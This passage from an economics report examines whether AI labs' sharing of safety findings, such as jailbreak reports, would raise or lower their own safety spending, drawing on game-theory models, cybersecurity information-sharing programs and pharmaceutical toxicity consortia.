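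This assumes that members notice when someone conceals a finding, which is difficult because they would have to know about something nobody reported. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can still cooperate if an imperfect rating system assesses their reports, or if members tell each other whom they suspect of holding back. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't publish what each member contributes, so outsiders can't tell whether it does anything similar. (How much members of ISACs contribute is a question for the evidence from cybersecurity.)

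Naghizadeh and Liu hold security spending fixed, so their result concerns only disclosure. If repeated interaction led labs to share interchangeable work, the earlier models imply that their safety budgets would fall.

### Warnings that give away a lead

When a lab warns about a dangerous capability, rivals may also learn that it has built a very capable model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it began helping defenders fix them. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses this case to introduce a model of when labs warn and how rivals respond. The announcement also included benchmark results, so rivals didn't have to infer Mythos Preview's capabilities from the warning alone. Ding notes that public records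 can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

In the model, a lab has verifiable evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. The evidence doesn't reveal how advanced the lab's research is. Publishing brings the lab a benefit b, from the precautions that others then take and any reward for publishing. It also has a cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C. A rival sees the published evidence and either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates its capability research. If the rival accelerates, the lab that published loses K_H if it is advanced and a smaller amount, K_L, if it is less advanced, because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead.

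Suppose C is 10, K_H is 4, K_L is 2, and 60 percent of labs with such evidence are advanced, a share Ding calls q. The rival wants to accelerate only if it thinks the sender is more than 40 percent likely to be advanced, a threshold Ding calls u.

When the benefit is 2.8, the only stable outcome is for the rival to accelerate after half of all warnings. Advanced labs then report 8 percent of their findings and less advanced labs 18 percent, so exactly 40 percent of warnings come from advanced labs. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of lab would report equally often, 60 percent of warnings would come from advanced labs, and the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, an advanced lab would lose 4 to gain 2.8 and would never report. Every warning would then come from a less advanced lab, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

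More generally, when q is above u, the probability that the rival accelerates is b/b†, up to a maximum of 1, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

With these numbers, b† is 5.6. Raising the benefit from 2.8 to 4.2, for instance with a subsidy, therefore raises the probability from one half to three quarters:

| Benefit of reporting | 2.8 | 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that advanced labs report | 8% | 12% |
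| Findings that less advanced labs report | 18% | 27% |
| Warnings that come from advanced labs | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | 50% | 75% |

The subsidy increases the number of warnings by 50%, but acceleration becomes more than twice as frequent overall. Someone looking only at the warnings would miss this, because the mix of labs sending them hasn't changed.

The rival in Ding's model chooses when to do capability research and has no safety budget, so the results don't show whether warnings raise or lower safety spending. They do suggest that a voluntary pool will lack many of the most advanced labs' findings, which are probably the ones other labs most need.

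Warnings can still make an accident less likely. If a lab's only reward for reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when the precautions outweigh the danger from a faster rival. With a subsidy, it may warn even when they don't. Suppose the precautions that follow each warning lower the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and acceleration raises it by 4. At a benefit of 2.8, a warning lowers the probability by 1 point on average. At 4.2, the extra warnings eliminate the safety gain.

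Ding also considers a confidential channel to defenders that the rival can't see. Suppose labs can choose between a public warning worth 2.8 and a confidential one worth only 2.4 because it reaches fewer defenders. The rival then accelerates after 10 percent of public warnings instead of 50, and labs report about 25 percent of their findings instead of 12. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is also confidential, but its recipients are the rivals themselves. To get the benefit of Ding's channel, a lab would have to report to a government institute or another body that didn't reveal who had sent the warning.

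The rival accelerates because it thinks it can still catch up. Ding notes that if the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival instead. The rival learns from a warning that a lead may exist, but not how to close it. Full publication of capability findings, which slows labs down in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, would give the rival the means to catch up.

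### Research that draws others in

A lab may also share findings because it wants rivals to do more research. In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) study people who repeatedly choose between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff they can learn only if someone tries it. Everyone sees everyone else's results, so each person is tempted to let others do the experiments. But a good result can also persuade others to experiment, and the first person then learns from their work. Bolton and Harris call this the encouragement effect.

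Suppose a safety experiment costs a lab $10 million and is worth only $8 million to it directly. But there is a 20 percent chance of a promising result, and if the lab shares that result, a rival will start follow-up work worth $15 million to the first lab. That chance adds $3 million to the experiment's average value, bringing it to $11 million, so the lab runs it. Sharing helps the lab here because the rival does more research as a result, whereas in Gordon and colleagues' model it hurts the lab because the rival does less.

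Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, identify two conditions for the effect. The first lab's experiment must make others more likely to experiment later, and their later work must be valuable to the first lab. In the example, the first condition would fail if the rival had planned the follow-up anyway, and the second would fail if the rival kept its results private. The effect also disappears if one success settles the question, because the first lab then has nothing more to learn from others.

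A working jailbreak largely settles whether a safeguard can fail. Other labs may spend money to fix the flaw, but the lab that found it gains little from watching them try the same prompt. A promising method for detecting deception in a model leaves many more questions open, such as whether it works on other models and whether training can defeat it. The encouragement effect is therefore likely to be stronger for open-ended research than for the warnings that seem to make up most of what labs share through the Forum.

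Even where the effect exists, labs still free-ride. Keller and Rady find that labs in this position do too little research in every equilibrium they consider. If all the labs behave alike, research slows almost to a stop as they become pessimistic, because each hopes another will run the next experiment. They can all do better by taking turns, with one lab experimenting while the others wait.

These results assume that participants respond only to how promising the research looks, not to who has done their share. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) drops that assumption and lets the others stop experimenting permanently if one participant shirks. This threat can eliminate free-riding when each result is only weakly informative, but can only reduce it when successes are rare and reveal a lot. As with disclosure, the threat works only if labs can see what others are doing, so they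 would have to show each other their research efforts as well as their results.

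## Evidence from cybersecurity information sharing

Companies have formally exchanged findings about cyberattacks since the late 1990s, so cybersecurity should be a good field for studying whether members of a sharing group contribute and how their security budgets change. One large exchange run by the US government has good records of who contributes. There is much less evidence on budgets, because most studies measure breaches or count security products.

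### How an ISAC works

An ISAC collects reports of attacks and weaknesses from companies in one industry, analyses them and sends warnings and advice to its members. The US government began encouraging industries to set up these centres in 1998, and the financial sector founded its own, FS-ISAC, a year later. Retailers did not set up their own until May 2014 (Maasberg and Liu, *Network Effects and Data Breaches*, 2015). More than 50 companies contributed to its design, including Target, where investigators had found malicious software in December 2013. In September 2014, Home Depot was breached, apparently with a new variant of the same software. Attackers often reuse their tools like this, so a prompt report from one victim can help other companies protect themselves.

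FS-ISAC had over 7,000 members by June 2010. *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (Liu, Zafar and Au, 2013) describes five levels of membership, from Core to Platinum, each with its own fee. Services included automatic data feeds, conference calls about threats and a directory of members' contacts. Sharing was voluntary, so a company could pay for warnings without sharing any findings of its own.

Liu and colleagues argue that such rules lead to free-riding or to no sharing at all. They cite Heartland Payment Systems, a payment company they list as an FS-ISAC member, which in January 2009 announced a breach very similar to one the retailer TJX had reported in 2007. But they note that these kinds of attack, and the defences against them, were already well documented. Part of the problem may have been that companies didn't act on information they could easily have found, which more sharing wouldn't fix.

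Liu and colleagues' model can't show whether an ISAC changes how much its members spend, because it fixes each firm's security budget in advance. A bank with a $10 million budget that pays a $100,000 ISAC fee has $9.9 million left for its own technology, whatever it learns from other members. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that most organisations set their security budgets before the financial year begins. If so, sharing would affect spending only from the following year.

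### How few participants contribute

The best records of contribution come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run since 2016. AIS is separate from the ISACs, which can join it along with companies, government agencies and foreign partners. Participants connect a server to the system and receive indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a malicious website. Participants can also send indicators for CISA to pass on. They pay nothing, and CISA spends about $1 million a month running the system.

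In the early years of CISA's indicator-sharing program, few participants contributed. *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that only 2 of 188 participants shared indicators with CISA in 2017 and 9 of 252 did in 2018. About 96 percent of participants in 2018 therefore only received indicators.

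The inspector general's later review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), shows how little the volume of sharing had to do with the number of participants:

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
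| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

In 2022, a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing, and the total fell by 92 percent. In 2024, one cybersecurity platform that passes on its customers' data supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. The volume almost returned to its 2020 level, with about a third as many participants.

This record fits the theory that firms withhold findings because sharing lets rivals cut their own budgets. But many AIS participants don't compete with each other, so there must be other reasons. CISA officials told the inspector general that some federal agencies didn't want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders, and that others thought they had nothing new to offer. Some participants also had technical problems, such as incompatible file formats.

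Receiving indicators also took work. For the 2020 review, the inspector general asked 17 participants about the quality of the indicators they received. Eleven said the indicators lacked the context they needed to decide what to do, and six had to add information from other sources. For the 2025 review, the inspector general approached 135 participants. The ten private participants who responded found AIS useful, but satisfied users may have been more willing to reply.

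A pool with few contributors can still reduce spending. Suppose five labs do interchangeable safety work and each wants a safety level of 100. If only one lab shares, at a rate of one half, it spends 100 and the other four spend 50 each, so total spending falls from 500 to 300. If all five shared at that rate, total spending would fall to 166.7.

Relying on one contributor is also risky. If that lab stopped sharing, each of the others would have to double its spending to stay as safe as before. A lab that had cut half its safety team couldn't do this quickly. The Frontier Model Forum has far fewer members than AIS, so it should at least notice more easily when one of them stops sharing.

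### The 2015 act and the security industry

AIS implements part of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act also covers sharing between private companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. The act protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share cyberthreat information in the ways it permits, and it exempts that information from disclosure laws.

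Yang, Kwon and Lee (2020), in *The impact of information sharing legislation on cybersecurity industry*, tested whether the act led firms to invest more in security. They studied the companies that sell security products rather than measuring firms' spending directly. Their main measure was Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. After the act, Tobin's Q improved at US security companies relative to companies in other businesses. When they analyzed large and small security companies separately, they found that the large ones benefited, with a higher Tobin's Q and faster sales growth.

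Tobin's Q is a weak measure of customer spending. Suppose a security company's assets would cost $1 billion to replace and investors value the company at $2 billion, which gives a Q of 2. If investors become more optimistic and value it at $2.2 billion, Q rises to 2.2 even if customers spend no more. Faster sales growth is better evidence, but large companies may have taken sales from small ones. Customers may also have bought products to replace work their own staff used to do, so their total security spending could have stayed the same or fallen.

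Security companies could also have gained from parts of the act that have little to do with sharing. The act lets organisations have private companies monitor and secure their systems, and it gives private companies legal protection for this work. The Congressional Research Service warns that the market for security services might collapse without the act's authorisations. Only two participants sent indicators to AIS in 2017, so contributions from companies can't explain much of the gain, though participants did receive indicators from the government.

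Congress has since let the act lapse twice, but no published study appears to have used either lapse to test the act's effect on security spending. The act first expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it on November 12, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It expired again on January 30, 2026, for only a few days.

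Both lapses would make poor tests. They were short compared with a yearly budget cycle, and the first coincided with a partial government shutdown, which could have affected sharing in other ways. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also notes that the renewal of February 3, 2026 applied retroactively from the original expiry. Companies that expected a retroactive renewal had less reason to change what they did.

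In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, said he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing. He added that uncertainty about the information-sharing law had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. This suggests that established relationships can survive a gap in legal protection, but Daniel was describing sharing, and members' budgets could have changed differently.

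As of early December 2026, the act is in force but due to expire on December 11. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, while the Senate's would not. The act doesn't specifically mention AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he would like Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks. Until it does, frontier labs can't be sure the act protects everything they might want to tell each other.

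### Hospitals that joined an exchange

*Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* (Zhang, Wattal and Pang, 2024) is the study that comes closest to measuring both security investment and protection. It examines whether American hospitals become more or less likely to suffer a data breach when they join a health information exchange, a network through which healthcare providers send each other patients' records.

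The study covered more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015 and compared changes at hospitals that joined with changes at those that had not. For example, if the share of hospitals with a breach fell from 5 to 4 percent among those that joined and rose from 5 to 6 percent among the others, the estimated effect of joining would be minus 2 percentage points.

*Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* (2025), a summary from Temple University's Translational Research Center, reports that joining reduced the probability of a breach by 35 percent. Hospitals also adopted more IT security applications after they joined. In an earlier version of the study, in Zhang's *Three Essays on the Economics of Information Security* (2022), hospitals had at least one breach in about 4 percent of yearly observations. A 35 percent reduction from that rate would be about 1.4 percentage points.

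Hospitals that join an exchange might already have been planning to improve their security, so the researchers also compared joiners with similar hospitals and used regional participation to predict which hospitals would join. The regional method assumes that other hospitals' participation affects a hospital's breaches only by making that hospital more likely to join. This is doubtful because attacks can spread between members, so a member's risk may depend directly on how many others have joined.

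Zhang's model shows why hospitals might spend more. Let e be a hospital's level of protection, which costs ce²/2, and let L be its loss from a breach. The chance of a breach at the first of two hospitals in an exchange is

B − βe₁ − γe₁e₂

where B is the chance with no protection, β is how well a hospital's own protection stops direct attacks, and γ is how well the exchange's rules help stop attacks that come through the other hospital. Each hospital chooses

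e = βL/(c − γL)

Outside an exchange there is no γ term, so the hospital chooses βL/c.

With invented numbers, let L be 100, c be 200, and β and γ both be 0.4. Joining raises protection from 0.20 to 0.25 and security spending from 4 to 6.25. Joining also gives attackers more data to steal, so B rises. If B rises from 12 to 15 percent, the chance of a breach still falls from 4 to 2.5 percent. If B rises to 17 percent instead, the chance of a breach rises to 4.5 percent, even though the hospital spends 6.25 in both cases.

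Joining changes spending only through γ, which raises it by making each hospital's protection more valuable when the other is well protected. The model thus assumes from the start that the hospitals' choices are strategic complements.

In practice, γ stands for rules and technical standards. Hospitals that join an exchange sign agreements on handling data. A hospital that suffers a breach must tell the other participants and deal with it, and an exchange can cut off a hospital that doesn't cooperate. The reduction in breaches was larger in states that had passed laws on the security of these exchanges, which also suggests that obligations mattered.

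It is less clear which breaches fell. Zhang's 2022 version of *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* found fewer hacking incidents and no significant change in internal breaches, but a summary of another early version reports fewer insider breaches and no significant change in outsider breaches. These results point to different explanations, because stronger defences against hackers wouldn't do much about careless or dishonest staff.

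Other researchers found that exchanges made breaches more likely. *Assessing the impact of health information exchange on hospital data breach risk* (2023) covers 4,936 hospitals from 2010 to 2017. The probability of an IT-related breach was 0.672 percentage points higher three years after a hospital began exchanging records. The increase appeared among hospitals that exchanged data with outside providers, but not among those that exchanged it with inside providers. *Are we neglecting the influence of national culture* used five years of data on US hospitals and also found that breaches increased when hospitals adopted exchanges.

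These studies used different data, and the one with 4,936 hospitals had two more years in which problems could appear. They leave real doubt about whether joining an exchange prevents breaches, but they don't contradict the finding that hospitals adopted more security applications. A hospital could buy more protection and still suffer more breaches if it had become a more attractive target.

The larger problem with applying the study to AI labs is that the hospitals shared patients' records rather than security findings. A lab that receives a rival's list of jailbreaks can spend less on looking for jailbreaks, but a hospital can't replace its security work with another hospital's medical records. The study therefore couldn't detect free-riding on shared findings. It is better evidence about what happens when an exchange exposes its members to each other's weaknesses and requires them to protect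 themselves.

### Attacks on a firm and on its peers

Hospitals strengthened their defences under new rules, but a firm could also spend more because a shared finding changes its view of the danger, as in August and colleagues' 2025 study of shared threat signals.

A made-up example shows how this could affect two firms' combined spending. Suppose each firm would lose 100 in a breach, and a firm that spends x has a breach with probability 1/(1 + x) if someone attacks it. One firm thinks the chance of an attack is 10 percent and spends 2.16, while the other thinks it is 60 percent and spends 6.75. If they pool their evidence and agree on 35 percent, each spends 4.92. The first firm adds 2.75 and the second cuts 1.83, so their combined spending rises by 0.92.

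Their combined spending rises by about 10 percent, even though their average estimate of the danger hasn't changed. If both had instead concluded from the evidence that the chance was 10 percent, their combined spending would have halved. A pool of mostly bad news should therefore raise spending more than one that also includes reassuring results.

There is fairly good evidence that firms respond to attacks on themselves. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. It matched each with an organisation of similar size in the same industry that had not disclosed an attack, and compared the security products both groups used in 2018 and 2022.

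| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of security product (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 |
| Core types (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| Total security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 |

Both groups expanded their security, but the attacked organisations added about 0.9 more types of product than the others, and only they added core types, such as firewalls. The difference in the total number of products was not statistically significant. The study measures products rather than spending, and the attacked organisations may have differed from the others in ways that industry and size don't capture.

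These attacks were public, so similar organisations could have heard about them and responded too. The comparison group still added fewer types of product, which suggests that organisations respond less to news of someone else's attack than to an attack of their own. But some of the comparison group's expansion may have been a response to that news, and the study can't separate this from the general growth in security spending. Doing so would require comparing firms that received early or detailed warnings with firms that didn't.

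Hajizada and colleagues also cite a study in which Finnish security managers tended to follow other firms when choosing security products. Such imitation would make security spending a strategic complement even if firms exchanged no technical findings. A pool that let members see each other's defences could encourage this imitation. But a lab that saw its rivals cutting their safety teams might also feel free to cut its own.

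Breaches at other firms can also make companies less open. Another of Zhang's essays finds that public companies wrote less informative descriptions of cyber risk in their annual reports after breaches at other companies in their industry. The decline was larger at companies with less IT security protection and smaller at those with high security investment. In a voluntary pool, the members with the most weaknesses to report may likewise be the least willing to report them.

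### Breaches are not budgets

A change in the number of breaches after firms join an exchange would not show whether they spend more or less on security. Breaches and budgets can fall together, as in Gordon and colleagues' model, and the example of two hospitals illustrates that more breaches need not mean less spending. Breach records also depend on what firms notice and report. A firm that learns from an exchange how to detect intrusions may report more of them because it used to miss some.

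Counts of security products are closer to spending, but they leave out prices and staff. A hospital could add three cheap applications and leave an expensive security post empty. Both studies that counted products found increases, one among hospitals that joined an exchange and the other among organisations that had suffered an attack. Neither increase came from receiving a rival's findings, so these results don't contradict the prediction that such findings replace a firm's own work.

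The cybersecurity evidence gives little reason to expect that sharing warnings alone will raise a lab's safety spending, but it doesn't show that spending will fall. There is more reason to expect an increase if membership comes with obligations. Hajizada and colleagues cite earlier work showing that compliance obligations often drive firms' security investments, which fits what happened at the hospitals. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement limits how members may use the information they receive, but requiring every member to meet a minimum standard of protection would be closer to what the hospitals signed.

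## Evidence from drug companies' research consortia

Drug companies face much stricter rules than the security rules hospitals had to follow when they joined an exchange. They can't sell a new medicine until they have convinced a regulator that it is safe enough. Since the 2000s, rival drug companies have also pooled what they know about toxicity. They are therefore a useful case of competitors that share safety findings but must still test their own products. There is good evidence on how outside knowledge affects drug companies' research, though most of it concerns the search for new medicines rather than safety testing.

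### Why rivals pool toxicity data

Drug companies compete to find promising molecules and bring them to market first, and they used to treat toxicity data as part of that competition. According to the University of Vienna, a partner in one of the projects described below, companies left the results of their safety studies in their own archives once the studies had served their original purpose.

*Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases and colleagues, 2012) reports that about 35 percent of drug projects fail because of toxicity found before human trials. A company that learns early that a similar molecule damaged rats' livers at another company can avoid the expense of developing its own version. The company that shares the result loses little, because its rival can't sell a warning that a molecule is toxic. But companies do want to hide the molecule's exact structure, which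 could reveal what they are working on.

### Shared tests for kidney damage

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium began in 2006 under the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), an American nonprofit. Its members share methods for detecting organ damage caused by drugs and check each other's methods. When the first results came out, C-Path said that more than 200 scientists from the sixteen largest drug companies and nonprofit research organisations were collaborating, with advisers from the US and European regulators. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, an overview of its work, lists groups on the kidneys, liver, blood vessels and muscles, and on cancers that drugs cause without damaging DNA.

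The kidney group produced the best-known results. The usual sign of kidney damage is a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, but certain substances in urine can reveal it earlier. In May 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterpart accepted seven of these markers for laboratory research on experimental drugs, as *Food and drug administration’s critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* reports. Ten years later, the FDA accepted a panel of six markers for early trials in healthy volunteers, according to *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury*.

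A company can use a marker that regulators have accepted without contributing to the consortium. C-Path has also built a public collection of marker data, which it describes in *Biomarker Data Repository (BmDR)* (2025). Some members seem to have paid more than others. C-Path's *FDA accepts qualification plan for urine biomarker panel to allow earlier detection* names six companies that helped fund the work on kidney markers in human trials, while the consortium has had as many as eighteen corporate members. The others may have contributed samples or staff time instead.

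Free-riding matters less if no company would have done the work alone. Suppose it costs $16 million to show that a marker works, and the marker is worth $5 million to each of sixteen companies. None would pay the full amount alone, but all would gain by paying $1 million each. Pooling raises their combined spending from nothing to $16 million. Each company also has to pay to run the new test on its own drugs, and a bad result may lead to further studies.

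### Toxicity reports from company archives

The European eTOX project pooled old reports of animal studies and used them to build software that predicts toxicity. According to IMIM (2010), a research institute in Barcelona that took part, the project started in 2010 with thirteen drug companies, seven academic groups and five smaller firms, and had a budget of €13 million. The Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry, funded it. The project was meant to last five years but ran for seven.

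Joining eTOX gave companies a reason to spend money on knowledge they already owned. Briggs and colleagues note that none of the thirteen companies could use its own records to answer a question as simple as which kind of drug-induced liver damage was most common in rats. Very few companies had organised their archives, because doing so took a lot of time and money. Members of eTOX had to find suitable reports, get permission to release them, and either enter the data themselves or hire a contractor. By early 2012, they had identified 2,091 reports, but only 15 were in the database. By the end of the project, they had extracted 8,047 studies from more than 7,000 reports, according to the eTOX Consortium's *IMI1 Final Project Report* (2017).

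The companies gave their data to an "honest broker", a British nonprofit called Lhasa Limited, which controlled access. Each company decided whether all members could see each of its reports. If not, only the owner could see the report, and a researcher who wanted to use it in a model had to sign a secrecy agreement with the owner. Companies could also mask the structure of a molecule, and all partners promised not to try to reconstruct masked structures.

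Even searching the database could reveal what a company was working on, so members could install the software on their own computers. AI labs might need something similar, because a lab that asks a pool how to test for a particular dangerous capability may reveal to its rivals that it has a model with that capability.

The companies joined to share data, but each chose how much to release. Briggs and colleagues expected that members could fully share only about 20 percent of the data sets at first. The eTOX Consortium reports that decisions about confidentiality delayed the researchers building the models, and that some companies contributed less than expected. It recommends that future projects set a target for shared data at the start. At the end of the project, the consortium planned to consider new data contributions when setting users' fees, which would give companies some reason to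 keep sharing.

Outsiders had less access while the project was running. *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction* describes how outsiders had to request specific data, and how the project then checked the data's confidentiality and reviewed the request.

### Shared trial methods

Companies can also share knowledge about how to run trials. Ten large drug companies founded TransCelerate BioPharma, a nonprofit, in 2012. Its members have written a common template for trial plans, which anyone can use, and have pooled data on patients who received a placebo or standard treatment. These data are less sensitive than results from patients who took a new drug because they reveal little about the drug.

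Pooling data on placebo patients could reduce spending without reducing what a company learns about its own drug. Suppose a trial would normally give 300 patients the new drug and 300 a placebo, at a cost of $50,000 per patient. If data from earlier trials could replace half the placebo group, the company would save $7.5 million. It would still give the drug to 300 patients and have the same chance to observe side effects. But the comparison would be less reliable if patients in the earlier trials were healthier or sicker than those in the new one, so the saving isn't always worth it.

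### What companies do after a rival's failure

The three consortia show how rivals can share, but they offer little evidence on how each company then changes its own research. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) offers better evidence, following 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014, each for one drug and one disease. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works, and about 16 percent of drugs that reach it eventually win approval.

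Krieger measured how often companies dropped a project in the six months after a rival announced that it had stopped a similar one. He compared these projects with others for the same disease that had been in phase II just as long but whose developers had received no such news.

| Rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological approach | +109% |
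| Different disease, same biological approach | +17% |
| Same disease, different biological approach | No significant change |

On average, companies dropped 1.2 percent of projects each quarter, so an increase of 109 percent would raise that to about 2.5 percent. In 2018, for example, the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which blocked an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited the competitor's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

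To check whether similar drugs were simply failing at about the same time for the same reason, Krieger looked only at projects that had recently entered phase II. Most of these wouldn't yet have had results from their own first trial. The effect was about the same size.

He estimates that without these lessons from rivals, companies would have kept projects going for 3.7 percent more quarters in total. Ending them sooner freed more than $2 billion. The study follows projects rather than companies' whole research budgets, so it can't show whether the money went to other drugs. It also can't show whether companies were right to end the projects.

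News of failures may also encourage companies to start more research. Krieger suggests that companies are willing to start riskier projects when they expect to learn from rivals, because they can give up sooner if the approach looks bad. Projects with more than five rivals using the same approach were about 24 percent more likely to end at any given time. Krieger's explanation resembles Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect, in which people experiment more because others may add to what they learn. Companies may therefore start more projects but spend less on each.

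Companies with a lot of their own data paid less attention to rivals. Projects in phase III, the last stage before approval, showed no significant response to rivals' failures in phase II. If AI labs behave similarly, news that a safety method has failed will matter most to labs that have just begun to try it.

Krieger could do this study because drug companies disclose their failures. They have to register trials publicly, and they usually tell investors when they end a project. An AI lab can often drop a safety method without telling anyone, so its rivals may spend money finding out that the same method doesn't work. Labs could reduce this waste by sharing which methods failed. That would probably lower spending on those methods, but the effect on total safety spending would depend on what labs did with the savings.

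### Research that helps companies use public science

Drug companies also learn from universities and government laboratories. In *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery* (1998), Cockburn and Henderson measured a company's connections to public research by how often its scientists wrote papers with publicly funded researchers. Better-connected companies were also better at discovering drugs. An earlier version, *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (1997), measured success at discovering drugs by the number of important patents per dollar of research.

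Cockburn and Henderson's *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2001) reports that, among ten large companies, differences in how well they used public science were associated with productivity differences of up to 30 percent. To keep up with public science, companies did their own basic research and often promoted scientists according to their reputation among outside researchers. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity, but the better-connected companies also employed more leading scientists, which could explain part of the productivity differences. Cockburn and Henderson hesitate to put too much weight on the 30 percent figure.

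Higher productivity can lower or raise a company's spending. A company that becomes 30 percent more productive can get the same number of patents for 23 percent less money, or it may spend more because each dollar produces more.

In a study cited by Cockburn and Henderson, Ward and Dranove looked at spending directly. They found that when the US National Institutes of Health spent 1 percent more on research, drug companies' research spending rose by 0.6 to 0.7 percent after six to ten years. Some of this increase may reflect new scientific opportunities that attracted both public and private funding. Still, public research doesn't seem to have replaced private research on the whole.

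This is weaker evidence about sharing among rivals, because a government laboratory doesn't usually compete for a drug company's customers. It supports the earlier suggestion that publicly funded safety research may reduce AI labs' own spending by less than a rival's research would.

### Open genetic data

Two studies of open genetic data also found that public knowledge can increase private research. *Charted Territory* (Kao, 2023) found that large public projects to map the genetic abnormalities in different cancers increased private investment in clinical trials by 66 percent. An earlier version put the increase at 50 percent, so the size depends on the data and methods.

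The increase was larger among established companies that had already tested drugs for related diseases. For example, a map might show that a company's existing drug targets a mutation that also occurs in another kind of cancer, which would give the company a reason to pay for a trial it hadn't considered. In this case, public information raises spending because it makes the company's existing drug more valuable.

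Tranchero found that genome-wide association studies, which compare many people's DNA to find genetic variants linked to a disease, also led companies to invest more. But about a third of the money went to false leads. Companies with more expertise in a disease area invested less in response than those with little, chose better targets, and were less likely to follow the false leads.

A shared list of possible weaknesses in AI models could have a similar effect. A lab without much expertise might spend money on false alarms, like the harmless answers that OpenAI's grader marked as failures. An experienced lab might spend less with the same list and still be as safe.

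But neither study is about safety. A company that finds a new use for a drug can earn money from it, while a lab that fixes a weakness may get no extra revenue. The 66 percent increase is therefore a poor guide to how much AI labs would add to their safety budgets.

### Less duplicated work or less care

If a company spends less on safety after joining a pool, it may have stopped duplicating others' work, or it may be taking less care. Suppose it used to spend $10 million a year developing safety tests and $40 million testing its own drugs. If it now pays $3 million a year towards shared tests and still spends $40 million testing its own drugs, its total falls from $50 million to $43 million, but it is no less careful. If the total falls to $35 million instead, the company has also cut $8 million from testing its own drugs. That could mean it is taking less care, unless better tests let it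 get the same information for less money.

Cutting duplicated work can go too far, because a company may stop a trial that is still worth finishing once the benefit to patients is counted. Suppose finishing a trial costs $30 million, and a successful drug is worth $200 million to the company. With a 30 percent chance of success, the company expects to gain $30 million. If a rival's failure lowers the chance to 10 percent, the company expects to lose $10 million and stops. But if the drug would be worth $500 million to patients and the company together, finishing the trial would still bring an expected gain of $20 million.

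AI labs could make the same kind of decision about safety research, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the lab. One failed attempt to detect deception in a model might persuade every lab to abandon the method, even though a different version would have worked. Krieger warns that learning from rivals can make companies crowd into some areas of research and leave others, and suggests subsidies for unusual approaches.

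To tell whether companies in a pool are duplicating less work or taking less care, a researcher would need to know what each company spent on its own safety testing before and after it joined. The eTOX Consortium's final report gives the number of studies, models and software tools, but not members' testing budgets. Krieger's study and the research on open genetic data don't separate safety testing from other research.

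Briggs and colleagues give a possible baseline of about 925 new repeated-dose animal studies a year, carried out by the companies in eTOX around 2012. A later fall to 800 might mean that the companies had fewer drugs to test, or that the database helped them reject bad molecules earlier. It would be more worrying if they had done fewer studies on each drug that went on to human trials. AI labs could keep similar records by counting the safety tests they run on each model before release and the serious problems they discover afterwards.

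Pay complicates the comparison further. Cockburn and Henderson cite work by Scott Stern showing that researchers will accept a lower salary for the chance to do interesting science. If an AI lab joined a pool and let its safety researchers publish more, it might be able to hire the same people for less. Its safety spending would then fall even though it did just as much research.

### The minimum that regulators require

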